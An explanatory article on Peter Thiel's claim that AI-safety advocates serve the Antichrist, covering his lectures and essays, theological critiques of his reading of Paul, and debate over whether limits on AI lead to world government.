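# Peter Thiel's claim that AI safety serves the Antichrist: the criticism and his replies

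## What Thiel says about the Antichrist and AI safety

Peter Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. Since 2024 he has argued in interviews, closed lectures and magazine essays that people who want to slow or regulate artificial intelligence are helping to prepare the Antichrist's rule. In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a deceiver who opposes Christ, or poses as him, before the end of the world. Thiel is referring to people in or around AI safety, the research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Some of them favour international limits on AI, which Thiel thinks lead towards a world government. Theologians, journalists and AI-safety advocates have disputed both his theology and his politics.

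A long interview with Thiel and two of his essays are public. His lectures were private, and outsiders know about them from recordings that reached journalists and from a few people who attended. The passages in which he calls particular AI-safety advocates the Antichrist's helpers come from those recordings, and neither essay contains similar statements.

### Four terms

Thiel explained most of his terms on 8 October 2024, in a two-part interview with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. He said "Antichrist" can mean a type, a system or a person. The types were men who wanted to rule the world, such as Nero and perhaps Napoleon. Communism was a system with the same aim. The person would be the final dictator of a one-world state. Thiel does not settle on one of these meanings, which makes some of his later remarks hard to interpret. He uses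 "Armageddon", the place in the Book of Revelation where the kings of the earth gather for the last battle, to mean destruction by war or technology.

"Katechon" is Greek for "that which restrains". Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians mentions something that holds back the "man of lawlessness" until his time comes, but never explains what it is. In the first part of the Hoover Institution interview, Thiel suggested as examples the better side of the Roman Empire, parts of the Catholic Church's political role, and the Austrian statesman Metternich after Napoleon. He thinks a restrainer can work for a time but not forever. In his view, anti-communism played this role during the Cold War. He considers the United States a natural candidate today for both the katechon and the Antichrist, because it leads both globalisation and the resistance to it.

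The remaining term, "legionnaires of the Antichrist", is Thiel's own and does not come from the Bible. According to Fortune (2026), he uses it for people who want to halt or tightly control science and technology for the sake of safety or the planet's survival.

### The argument in five steps

1. Some technologies could now destroy civilisation, and people are afraid of them. Thiel's list includes nuclear war, engineered bioweapons, environmental damage and autonomous weapons under AI control, and he grants that there is some truth in all of these fears. He follows René Girard, the literary scholar he befriended at Stanford, who read the Bible's apocalyptic prophecies as predictions of what human beings would do to each other with ever stronger weapons.

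2. Frightened people will accept an authority that promises to protect them. Thiel reaches this step through two works of fiction, Vladimir Solovyov's tale of the Antichrist (1900) and Robert Hugh Benson's novel *Lord of the World*. In both, a charismatic man takes over the world, and neither author explains convincingly how he manages it. Thiel calls this a plot hole and fills it with the atom bomb: after 1945 such a man could win power by talking about Armageddon all the time. His slogan would be "peace and safety", from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel sees nothing wrong with peace and safety as such. But the words buy far more power when the alternative is the end of everything than they would have bought in 1750.

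3. Only a world authority could keep the promise. Here Thiel relies on a secular writer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" that dangers of this kind call for effective global governance and extremely effective policing. Thiel draws out what that would mean for AI: to stop anyone anywhere from programming a dangerous system, the authority would have to monitor every keystroke.

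4. An authority with that much power would be the Antichrist's. Nothing would stand outside it to check it, and nobody could leave; Thiel compares it to East Germany with no escape. It would hold technology back. It would also be permanent, which is why he wants totalitarian world government on the same list of existential risks as nuclear war and AI. Nor does he expect it to deliver the safety it promised. In the biblical order of events the Antichrist comes first and Armageddon follows anyway, and Thiel imagines a world state under which the AI "still goes mad".

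5. People who spread the fear therefore help to bring this authority about, whether they know it or not. In 2024 Thiel only hinted at this. The Antichrist, he told Robinson, would probably appear as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, even "as an effective altruist". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and part of it works on the risks of AI.

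Thiel stated the first four steps on the record. The source for the fifth, as an accusation against named people, is the leaked lectures. He also hedges more than his reputation suggests. He called it a "speculative thesis" that the Antichrist would rise by talking about Armageddon, and said he did not know how literally to take the biblical accounts.

### The third way, and the danger of standing still

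*One World or None* was a 1946 propaganda film about atomic weapons. Thiel says "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is the same question in religious language, and he prefers the religious version because it makes people look for a third option. "One world or none" seems to cover every possibility, and since nobody wants no world, the listener ends up choosing world government. "Antichrist or Armageddon" presents two evils, so the listener starts to look for a way to avoid both. He thinks people should worry about both, but more about the Antichrist because hardly anyone does. He observes that a speaker can bring up Armageddon by pointing at the newspaper, but that people find it bizarre when someone mentions the Antichrist.

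He says much less about how to avoid both evils. On trade, he rejects both ending globalisation and trusting blindly that it will work out. He suggests that countries negotiate trade treaties but send negotiators who do not believe in free trade, because believers neglect the details. He also rejects a Christian withdrawal from public life, which he thinks would leave both evils unopposed. On AI, he judges that the new technologies are dangerous, but that a society that refuses to develop them is in even more danger. He does not give a test for telling an acceptable safeguard from a step towards the world state.

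That judgement depends on his account of economic stagnation. Thiel has long argued that progress since the late 1960s has been fast in computing and slow in almost everything physical. He says the average millennial is having a harder time than their parents did at the same age. He also calculates roughly that there are perhaps a hundred times as many PhDs today as in 1924, so even if science advances as fast as it did then, the average researcher achieves 99 per cent less. He gives several explanations for the slowdown, including regulation, but he has come to stress fear, arguing that people slowed down because science began to look like a trap.

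Thiel concedes that slowing down may have been the better choice for a while, because a world that had kept up the pace of the 1960s, with flying cars and supersonic travel everywhere, might have blown itself up by now. He fears that the slowness will become permanent. When the economy stops growing, one person can gain only at another's expense, and he expects such a society to turn nasty, then autocratic, then totalitarian. On this view, a freeze on technology would itself threaten freedom, apart from any threat posed by the authority enforcing it.

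### From the Hoover interview to Nashville

In 2024 Thiel told Robinson that he was not with the Luddites, but that if he had to score Silicon Valley's debate about AI, the effective altruists were "winning the argument" that the technology has many dangerous corner cases and that people should be careful with it. He complained that people who worry about existential risks are not apocalyptic enough, because each worries about only one danger, such as climate change or nuclear weapons. He wanted to put them all in a room to fight over priorities, with world government added to the list of dangers.

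Thiel was already lecturing on the Antichrist in private before the series that made his argument famous. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* lists earlier talks at Oxford, Harvard and the University of Austin. The series consisted of four off-the-record lectures of about two hours each, held at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco from 15 September to 6 October 2025. The Acts 17 Collective, a Christian non-profit for the technology world, hosted them. Recordings soon reached several newsrooms, and The Washington Post published *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private 'Antichrist lectures'* (2025) on 10 October. Thiel may not have minded, since he joked during one lecture that secrecy was good marketing (Clarke, 2025, *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'*).

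In the opening lecture, according to the recording quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the 17th or 18th century would have been an evil scientist, a Dr. Strangelove, while the Antichrist of the 21st is a Luddite whose aim is to end science altogether. He described this figure as "someone like Greta or Eliezer", referring to the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2005. In the second lecture, as quoted in Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, Thiel gave Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg as examples of the "legionnaires of the Antichrist", who "argue for world government to stop science".

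AI took up only part of the series. In the third lecture Thiel described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as features of an "Antichrist-like system" that already exists. *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'*, a hostile commentary from The Nerd Reich, quotes transcripts in which he also predicts a "youthful conqueror", on the grounds that Christ and Alexander the Great both died at 33.

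*Voyages to the End of the World*, the essay Thiel published that autumn, is much gentler. He wrote it with Sam Wolfe for the November 2025 issue of the religious magazine *First Things*. It uses four works of fiction to explore whether science will summon the Antichrist or suppress him. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), a scientific college appears to run an island, but Thiel and Wolfe argue that the island's true ruler is the Antichrist. Jonathan Swift replied in *Gulliver's Travels* by portraying scientists as tyrants or fools.

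Thiel's argument is clearest in his and Wolfe's reading of two comics. In Alan Moore's *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions, and the terrified Americans and Soviets set up a world government. This plot illustrates the second and third steps of the argument. Eiichiro Oda's *One Piece* takes place eight centuries after such a government came to power. The government has suppressed old technology and orders the execution of the scientist who reveals it. Thiel and Wolfe answer the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" with "Neither", and they hope for new miracles and new technologies. They mention AI as one of several modern fears, but they don't accuse any AI-safety advocate of anything or use the word "legionnaire".

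Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March, and in July he published a second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, in First Things. He then lectured in Nashville on four Mondays from 28 September to 19 October. Hundreds of people attended the first evening at the Grand Lodge of Tennessee, where the rules barred journalists, pens and notebooks. Motycka reports in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures* that the Nashville Scene had recordings and full transcripts within an hour of the end.

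The best evidence for the first two Nashville evenings is a set of recordings that Politico obtained. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) quotes Thiel as saying that former President Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV had seized on AI because it is unpopular and they wanted to be popular. He said that Obama knew his party had no ideas but could at least oppose AI, and that the pope, who had published an encyclical on AI in May, needed a distraction from the Church's abuse scandals. Thiel accuses both men of opportunism, but in the quoted passages he does not call either of them a legionnaire or the Antichrist. In San Francisco he had already worried that Vice President JD Vance was "too close to the Pope", because he fears any fusion of religious and state power. His tone towards effective altruism changed more. He told the audience that the movement,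 which had been winning the argument in 2024, had now "brainwashed" many of the people working on AI.

### Antichrist, type or helper

Critics often report that Thiel calls his opponents the Antichrist, as Clarke's headline does with regulators. The magazine Arc takes him to mean that anyone who helps bring about the world state by warning of disaster is a lower-case antichrist. Hale's (2025) article about the pope has the visible headline *JD Vance's Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, but the title in the page's metadata says that Thiel suggests Leo "is Antichrist".

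In these quotations, Thiel treats AI-safety advocates as helpers of a ruler who has not yet appeared, and he thinks that ruler will resemble them. He has not said that any of them is the Antichrist. Reason, which had recordings of all four San Francisco lectures, found that he never explicitly identifies the Antichrist, and a year later the Nashville Scene headlined its report on the last lecture *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*. An attendee at the third and fourth Nashville evenings had the impression that Thiel was hedging (*Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*, VisuNews, 2026).

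Thiel caused some of the confusion himself. In consecutive lectures, he described the same people as legionnaires, who are followers, and as the sort of person the Antichrist would be ("someone like Greta or Eliezer"). The second description is close to what he elsewhere calls a type. Even Arc's lower-case antichrists have some basis in his writing, since he and Wolfe quote the statement in the first letter of John that there are already "many antichrists".

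It is less certain whether the helpers know what they are doing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the legionnaires as unwitting and naive, not villains, but those are the journalist's words. In the quoted remark, Thiel describes what Yudkowsky and the others argue for, but not whom they believe they serve. Lichtenberg's reading fits the rest of the argument better than the alternative, because an Antichrist who takes power by appearing to be the solution needs supporters who sincerely believe in that solution.

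## Christian criticism of his reading of scripture, and his answer

Thiel takes "peace and safety" and the katechon from Paul's two letters to the Thessalonians. Several theologians have concluded that neither passage supports him. Some of their objections weaken his argument about AI, while others affect only the religious language around it.

### "Peace and safety"

In 1 Thessalonians 5:3, Paul warns that when people say "peace and safety", sudden destruction will come upon them. Thiel connects this verse to the Antichrist, whom Paul does not mention there.

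The Jesuit theologian Antonio Spadaro gave the fullest reply to this reading in an interview with Gressani (2026), *Pourquoi l'Église de Léon XIV dit non*. Spadaro edited the journal La Civiltà Cattolica for twelve years and is now an undersecretary in the Vatican's department for culture and education. He explains that Paul was writing to people who expected Christ to return and wanted to know when. Paul told them that the day would come like a thief and surprise those who thought they had everything under control. The Greek word for safety, *asphaleia*, suggests firm ground on which nobody stumbles. On Spadaro's reading, Paul is attacking the complacency of people who think the world no longer needs saving, not peace itself.

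This matters for AI because the people Thiel accuses, such as Yudkowsky, are warning of danger, not declaring peace and safety. If the verse applies to the AI debate at all, it better fits people who say that the technology is under control and the fears are overblown. Thiel could answer that Paul is describing the last stage, when the world state is already in place and assures everyone that all is well. But Paul doesn't say how the false security comes about. The verse can illustrate Thiel's prediction, but it gives no reason to believe that warnings about technology lead to that false security.

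Spadaro also traces how Thiel got from the verse to regulation in his Rome lectures. Thiel first identified "peace and safety" with the language of the United Nations, the European Union, disarmament agreements and climate treaties. He then tied it to what he calls an "unjust peace", which achieves calm by sacrificing freedom. He put the chance of an unjust peace at 60 per cent, against perhaps 20 per cent for a just one and well under 20 per cent for a third world war. Spadaro thinks the worry is sound, and gives the example of the Yalta settlement of 1945, which brought stability to Europe by leaving half the continent in servitude. But he objects that once these words are associated with the Antichrist, anyone who asks for de-escalation or common rules looks like a dupe or an accomplice, whatever the rules contain. He compares Thiel to the followers of the Baptist preacher William Miller,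 who were sure that Christ would return on 22 October 1844, and says that both reached their conclusion before turning to the Bible.

Another critic, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver (2025), reads the verse differently from Spadaro. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, he takes Paul to be warning against whoever *promises* peace and security, which is closer to Thiel's view. But Palaver then observes that the katechon, or restrainer, makes exactly that promise. If he is right, Thiel cannot easily use both passages, because the first warns against the katechon he finds in the second.

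Thiel's picture of an Antichrist who arrives as a benefactor has more support. R. R. Reno, the editor of First Things, introduced Thiel's first essay sympathetically in the magazine's *Agonistic End Times* in November 2025. Reno contrasts it with the thought of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who saw history as a long ascent towards God. In the Book of Revelation, history ends in a struggle, and everyone has to choose whom to serve. Reno credits Thiel and Wolfe with asking what the Antichrist would look like in an age that trusts progress, and his own answer is "a savior, a peacemaker and healer". But Reno's Antichrist also leads research teams and hides behind "inevitable trends", a description that would fit a regulator no better than a man who promises that AI will solve everything.

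### What holds the Antichrist back

The Catholic theologian Douglas Farrow makes a more basic objection in *Corrupting the Katechon*, an essay he wrote shortly after Thiel's second piece appeared in July 2026. He argues that neither Paul nor John would have thought "Antichrist or Armageddon?" a sensible question, because in the Bible the two are not alternatives: "Armageddon is Antichrist's doing and Antichrist's fate." In his view the only possible answer is "both", whereas Thiel and Wolfe answer "neither".

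Thiel partly agrees, since he too expects Armageddon to follow the Antichrist. He could reply that he uses the two names for a political choice, not to predict the order of the last days. But the biblical story has no third way like the one he is looking for, or at least none that people can find by their own ingenuity.

Farrow next argues that technology can neither summon nor restrain the Antichrist, though he grants that people can use it to serve him or to get in his way. It could summon or restrain him only if Christ and Antichrist were themselves products of science and technology. Farrow thinks the lust for power is what needs restraining, and faster innovation does not cure that. He also asks why Thiel and Wolfe show no interest in Jesus Christ. In their scheme, he says, Christ seems to stand for chaos, as Armageddon does, and the Antichrist for order, while free entrepreneurs keep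 both at bay. Spadaro noticed the same absence in Rome. According to Gressani's interview, Thiel told his audience at the start that he would not say much about Christ in the four lectures.

The point about technology depends on what Thiel thinks the katechon is, and his critics disagree about that. Farrow takes it to be the entrepreneur who keeps technology moving too fast for a world power to capture, though he admits that he has "innovated a little" here. The Catholic Herald similarly calls technological advancement "the enemy of tyranny" in its headline on Mulgrave (2026), *Peter Thiel's katechon theology*. Spadaro describes almost the reverse. In his account of the Rome lectures, the katechon includes regulation, bureaucracy and the precautionary principle, which prepare the way for the Antichrist by holding back progress.

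Neither version matches the examples Thiel gave in 2024, which were mostly states and political movements. He has also warned against settling the question. At his Oxford lectures the organisers handed out T-shirts reading "Don't immanentize the katechon", which Ferraresi (2025) explains as a caution against treating the restrainer as something identifiable in history. It is therefore unfair to say flatly that Thiel believes technology will hold back the Antichrist. The uncertainty also makes the concept of little use on AI, because a government cannot use it to decide whether to slow a laboratory down if the restrainer might be either the laboratory or the regulator.

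Palaver, an emeritus professor at Innsbruck, has worked on the katechon, or restrainer, since the early 1990s. Farrow says he introduced Thiel to the ideas of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who sided with the Nazis and put his faith in the katechon. Palaver argues that the katechon "contains" violence in both senses of the word, since it keeps violence in check and has violence inside it. By suppressing lawlessness it also postpones Christ's return, so a Christian cannot simply hope that it lasts. His example is Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor, who asks Jesus never to come back because Jesus disturbs the established order.

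Thiel's very large theory of history rests on two obscure verses in the second letter, and Palaver even doubts that Paul wrote the letter. Some scholars date it between about 80 and the early second century. Others put it in the 50s but think it came from a separate Jewish-Christian tradition. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part II* accepts the letter as Paul's, but adds that he never returned to the theme and that Christians should read it against the rest of his letters.

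Palaver first published his essay in February 2025, before the San Francisco lectures, so he was not responding to the charge against AI-safety advocates. He credits Thiel with seeing how easily a restrainer can turn into the Antichrist, but thinks Thiel relies too much on political power and too little on what their common teacher Girard came to believe. Girard wrote that the end is delayed "perhaps above all" by people who try to renounce violence and retaliation. The sentence appears in the French edition of *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning*, but Palaver notes that the English translation omits it.

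### Romans 13 and the authority of governments

For many centuries, Christians often took the state to be the restrainer, or katechon. Farrow writes that from Constantine to the end of Christendom, they often linked the katechon to Romans 13, where Paul says that rulers bear the sword to punish wrongdoers on God's behalf. On this view, a government that stops a company from releasing a dangerous machine is doing its proper work and helping to hold back evil. By Thiel's argument, the same act would help prepare for the Antichrist if it were part of a worldwide system.

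Romans 13 does not refute Thiel, however. Paul was writing about the rulers his readers already had, while Thiel mainly fears a single authority over the whole world. Thiel also counts the better side of the Roman Empire among the restrainers. Revelation 13 is darker and describes a beast that receives authority over every tribe and nation. Palaver adds that Paul endorsed the authorities only for the short term, because he expected Christ to return soon.

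Someone who accepts Paul's teaching in the chapter needs a reason beyond a law's safety purpose to think that the law leads to world tyranny. Palaver also denies that Christians must choose between rival empires and a world state. He borrows Pope Francis's image of a polyhedron, a solid with many faces, for a world in which peoples cooperate while each keeps its own character. He cites the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, who wrote that the restraining power is "not God" and "not without guilt", but that God uses it to keep the world from falling apart. On this view, Christians can support the restraints a government imposes without trusting that government too much.

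### The Rome lectures

Thiel gave his four lectures in Rome in mid-March 2026, at a private venue near the Vatican. According to Yuin Labs' *Termites*, the organisers were the Vincenzo Gioberti Cultural Association, an Italian group that wants to restore Catholicism to the centre of national identity, and the Cluny Institute, based at the Catholic University of America. They apparently once planned to hold the lectures at the Angelicum, the Dominican university where the future Pope Leo XIV wrote his doctoral thesis. After Italian newspapers reported this, the Angelicum said it was not organising the event. The National Catholic Reporter, citing the Associated Press, says that the Catholic universities first associated with the series later denied any official involvement. This distanced them from the event but was not a judgement on his theology.

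Thiel built the lectures around a table of opposites, and the interview with Spadaro reproduces one of the slides. On the katechon's side Thiel put what he called "Christian paganism", which included Constantine, the old Latin Mass, sacred violence, dynastic wealth and national conservatism. On the side of the eschaton, the final fulfilment of history, he put "hyper-Christianity", with Mother Teresa, liberation theology and non-violence. Spadaro (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Rome*, calls the scheme elegant but rigid, and thinks Thiel fitted the history of Christianity to a thesis he had already chosen. Thiel said he wanted to know whether we are in the month or the century before the end, but was not interested in the day or hour. Spadaro objects that this turns the Apocalypse, which means "unveiling" in Greek, into a tool for political forecasting.

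Spadaro says the poor, prayer and the Church as a living community are also missing. Still, he warns against dismissing Thiel. He thinks Thiel takes biblical prophecy seriously and senses that history has a direction, qualities he finds lacking in many Christians who reduce their faith to civic ethics. When Gressani asked whether Thiel's view was heresy, Spadaro replied that Thiel does not deny Christian truth but isolates one fragment of it and makes it absolute, and that this is what heresy means.

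Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI, used the word "heresy" in the title of his essay for the French journal Le Grand Continent, "American heresy: should Peter Thiel be burned at the stake?" Yuin Labs traces the title to Simone de Beauvoir's essay on whether to burn the Marquis de Sade. Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026) expresses uncertainty about whether it was a joke. Benanti's charge was largely political, and he was not asking for a trial.

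Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic*, a summary by the Vatican journalist Sandro Magister, quotes Benanti at length. Benanti accuses Thiel of treating democracy as a relic and of preparing a technical order run by an elite. He also objects on theological grounds that Thiel sees history as a cycle in which societies collapse into violence and start again, whereas Christians expect Christ's return to end history. Benanti seems to misread Thiel when he says that for Thiel salvation can come only "from a despotic world government". Thiel calls such a government the Antichrist's rule and has spent years arguing against it. Benanti may mean that Thiel's companies are leading there whatever Thiel believes, but that is a claim about the effects of his business, not about his doctrine.

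In *Peter Thiel & Co.'s Need for Theology* (Appia Institute, 2026), the Italian theologian Marcello Neri wrote that his colleagues had wasted an opportunity to ask why a man who has everything feels such a pressing need for theology. He also sees Thiel's trust in technology as a serious challenge to Catholic theologians, who teach that human freedom is strong enough to refuse God and be lost but rarely consider that it might contribute to salvation. Neri thinks Thiel gives them reason to reconsider. He argues for taking Thiel seriously without defending his reading of Paul.

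### "The Pope and the Antichrist"

Thiel replied in July with *The Pope and the Antichrist*, again written with Wolfe. It mentions Benanti in one sentence, without naming him, as a priest who had not attended the talk and wondered publicly about burning Thiel for "heresy against the liberal consensus". Benanti could not have attended, because his essay came out on 14 March and the slide from the lectures is dated 15 March. The joke makes Benanti look like an inquisitor for liberalism, but it does not address what he said about democracy.

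The essay contains an answer to the charge of circular history, though Thiel does not present it as one. He and Wolfe praise the medieval theologian Bonaventure for condemning the belief that the world is eternal, and they insist that for a Christian this world has a beginning and an end.

Most of the essay is about Pope Benedict XVI, born Joseph Ratzinger. Thiel says that he came to Rome hoping, even as a Protestant, "to be more Catholic than the average Catholic", and that this only requires listening to Benedict, who he says believed he was living in the end times. The essay's evidence for that belief starts with Benedict's 1957 thesis on Bonaventure. In 1988 he opened a lecture in New York with Solovyov's tale of the Antichrist, and in 2007, as pope, he had a cardinal speak about the tale to Vatican leaders. The strongest evidence comes from his last years. In 2015 he wrote to a Slovak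 politician that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding", and in 2018 he told his biographer that it was natural to fear this power in a society with an anti-Christian creed. Thiel and Wolfe conclude that Benedict was wrong to speak in hints for so long.

Thiel and Wolfe say Ratzinger suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who had been his colleague at Tübingen. Solovyov's Antichrist has an honorary doctorate from Tübingen, a detail Ratzinger mentioned more than once. The character also writes a best-seller, *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*, that reconciles every opposite. Küng devised a "World Ethos", a shared ethic for all religions, and taught that nations could have no peace until the religions did. The philosopher Robert Spaemann, a friend of Ratzinger's, attacked the project in a 1996 essay, and Thiel and Wolfe find his description of Küng's middle way uncannily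 like Solovyov's description of the book. Ratzinger referred readers to Spaemann's essay in a 2004 debate.

All this shows that Ratzinger opposed Küng's project and enjoyed the joke about Tübingen, but not that he thought Küng was the Antichrist. Thiel and Wolfe themselves say that Benedict never named a suspect. In their first essay, they had likewise found a hidden enemy of Christianity in Francis Bacon's text. In First Things' *Letters* (2026), a reader, Alan Heslop, asked why Bacon's learned friends and powerful enemies had all missed it. The magazine printed no reply from Thiel. A similar doubt applies to a secret that Benedict supposedly kept for sixty years. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* describes how many Christians have wrongly believed that they could see the signs of an imminent end, which would be reason enough for a pope to be careful.

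Neri accepts that the theme runs through Ratzinger's career but disputes its purpose. In Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026), he argues that Ratzinger used the Antichrist as a figure in church politics, against Catholics who were giving in to modernity, and that he was anxious about the end of an era in the Church rather than the end of the world. The 2015 letter fits this reading well, since Benedict asks in it for shepherds to defend the Church. The 2018 remark fits less well, because it concerns modern society as a whole. Neri also thinks that Thiel collects signs as if they were data and ends up with too many Antichrists for any of them to mean much.

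Some critics say that the essay casts Pope Francis as the Antichrist, which is only partly fair. Neri writes that in Thiel's version of Ratzinger's thought, Francis is the likely Antichrist. The National Catholic Reporter says that Thiel insinuated it. The church historian Massimo Faggioli (2026), in *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, says more cautiously, and more accurately, that Thiel leaves the question open. Thiel and Wolfe raise Francis as "one possibility" and support it with a medieval prophecy that the Antichrist would become pope after a virtuous predecessor. They then write, "Tempting as this theory is, Benedict suspected somebody else." They therefore reject the theory as an account of what Benedict believed, but they do not say what they believe themselves, and "tempting" is an odd word to choose if they wanted to dismiss the idea.

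Faggioli also objects that Thiel calls theologians who work for peace and dialogue between religions "antichrist". The essay makes that accusation about Küng, and only as a suspicion it attributes to Benedict. But its case against Küng rests largely on his hopes for peace and dialogue, so other theologians who share those hopes have some reason to feel accused too. Faggioli told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel thinks this is a time for war. The essay mocks an "obsession with peace", but it does not call for a war.

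The essay discusses AI even less. Lichtenberg presented it as a portrait of a technocrat who builds harmonised regulatory regimes and uses existential risk to justify them. Thiel has said similar things elsewhere, but the essay never discusses regulating AI. It mentions AI once, in a list of "existential dangers" that young people "understand and fear", alongside climate change, demographic collapse and nuclear weapons. Thiel and Wolfe do not mock that fear. They think an honest discussion of the apocalypse would have addressed it and taught the young about the "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes first. As in the lectures, they assume that "peace and safety" is the Antichrist's slogan, and they do not respond to Spadaro's reading of the verse.

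## Whether limits on AI lead to world government

Thiel's political argument could be right even if he misreads Paul's phrase "peace and safety" in 1 Thessalonians. If warnings about AI lead towards a world state that nobody can leave, people have good reason to be wary of those warnings.

### The accusation as an argument

Effective altruists have written out the accusation against them to see whether it holds together. In short form it goes like this:

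1. The Antichrist will promise peace and safety but create a stagnant global state.
2. AI is the only technology that offers much hope of avoiding stagnation.
3. So the Antichrist will try to slow and regulate AI in the name of peace and safety.
4. Effective altruists want to slow and regulate AI in the name of peace and safety.
5. Therefore effective altruists are the Antichrist.

This argument is cruder than the one Thiel gave Robinson, since it leaves out the frightened public that hands over its freedom. Even if the first four statements are true, the fifth does not follow, because people can do the same thing for different purposes, as when a burglar and a night watchman both try the doors of a building.

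The conclusion does not follow, because people other than the Antichrist also want to slow AI for the sake of safety, including several who build it. Tuddenham reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the pace at which its models gain new capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him.

The shared slogan is weak evidence that world dictatorship is coming, even if Thiel were to claim only that it is a warning sign. The more often a warning sign appears when nothing is wrong, the weaker the evidence it provides, and people regularly ask for safety rules on aircraft, medicines and food without world dictatorship following.

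He also doesn't need the fifth statement, because he accuses these people only of helping the Antichrist. But that charge holds only if slowing AI makes a world state more likely, and the five steps contain no argument for that. An effective altruist sent Thiel a draft of this reconstruction and got no answer.

A secular version of the argument is stronger. Totalitarian governments often come to power by claiming that they need special authority to protect people from a greater threat. One way to spot them early is to look for people who exaggerate a danger and demand a large sacrifice. AI safety supposedly fits this pattern because AI will not transform the world, and slowing it would cut off the only source of growth. The modest conclusion is that people should accept somewhat more risk from new technology in exchange for more growth.

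The historical premise is sound, since Hitler's government used the Reichstag fire of 1933 to suspend civil liberties within a day. But the test works only if we already know that the danger is exaggerated, and Thiel and the safety advocates disagree about that. An engineer who warns that a dam is about to burst also announces a great danger and demands a large sacrifice, and someone has to inspect the dam to find out whether the warning is right.

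Thiel expects governments to outlaw or regulate AI, as he thinks they did with earlier inventions. That is one reason to think the danger from AI is small, but if AI stays harmless because governments restrict it, its harmlessness does not show that the restrictions were unnecessary.

Thiel's position is better than this reconstruction because he grants that the fears about AI deserve to be taken seriously. A real emergency can also lead people to give a government powers that it never gives back. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a defence of the lectures, the investor Joe Lonsdale quotes Thiel's remark to Ross Douthat of The New York Times that one-world governance is people's "default political solution" to existential risks. Whether that is true of AI depends on what people are proposing.

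### What safety advocates have answered

In a statement to The Washington Post for its report on the San Francisco lectures, Yudkowsky said he understood that authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's view of AI regulation compatible with conventional Christian belief. Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025) reproduces the statement, which responds to Thiel's theology but does not address his political argument.

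The politics is harder for Yudkowsky, because his proposals go further than most. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay for Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wanted governments to track AI chips and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Countries would keep their own governments, and inspectors would monitor large computing centres rather than everything people do on computers. But no country could opt out. Thiel has a point about this proposal, since the lack of any way out is one of the things he fears most in a world state.

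Thiel knows these people and their ideas well. He spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong. Yet he tends to criticise their temperament. On the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, he said that effective altruists and the Bay Area's rationalists were close to Calvinism. They claim to be rational, he said, but believe they can never be right about anything, only perhaps "a little bit less wrong". Some effective altruists find his criticism disappointing because, they say, he objects to the movement's mood and politics without saying which of its technical claims he rejects.

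They also reply that their movement has worried for years about lasting totalitarianism, including in China. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought, for example, wrote a report called *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*. Thiel complained in 2024 that people who fear existential risks don't count world government among them. His complaint is fair about world government in particular, but less fair about tyranny in general.

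Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has made part of Thiel's case without his religious claims. Her essay *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI* (2025) uses the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, which lets many people experiment and correct their mistakes, and stasis, which tries to control the outcome. Toner thinks many ideas popular in AI safety lean towards stasis, because they would have a few trusted bodies keep powerful technology away from everyone else. She still takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and wants protections that leave room for experiment.

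This version is more useful than Thiel's because it gives safety advocates something to look for when comparing safeguards. Thiel might accept it. At least one sympathetic reader guesses that he would favour developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, an approach effective altruists call "differential technology development".

### How powerful Thiel thinks AI is

In June 2025 Thiel told Douthat that AI was "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society. He guessed that it was roughly on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, and he was not sure it would be enough to end the stagnation. In the transcript excerpt on the blog New Savanna (2025), he says he still broadly believes in the stagnation thesis, but that he never meant that progress had stopped completely.

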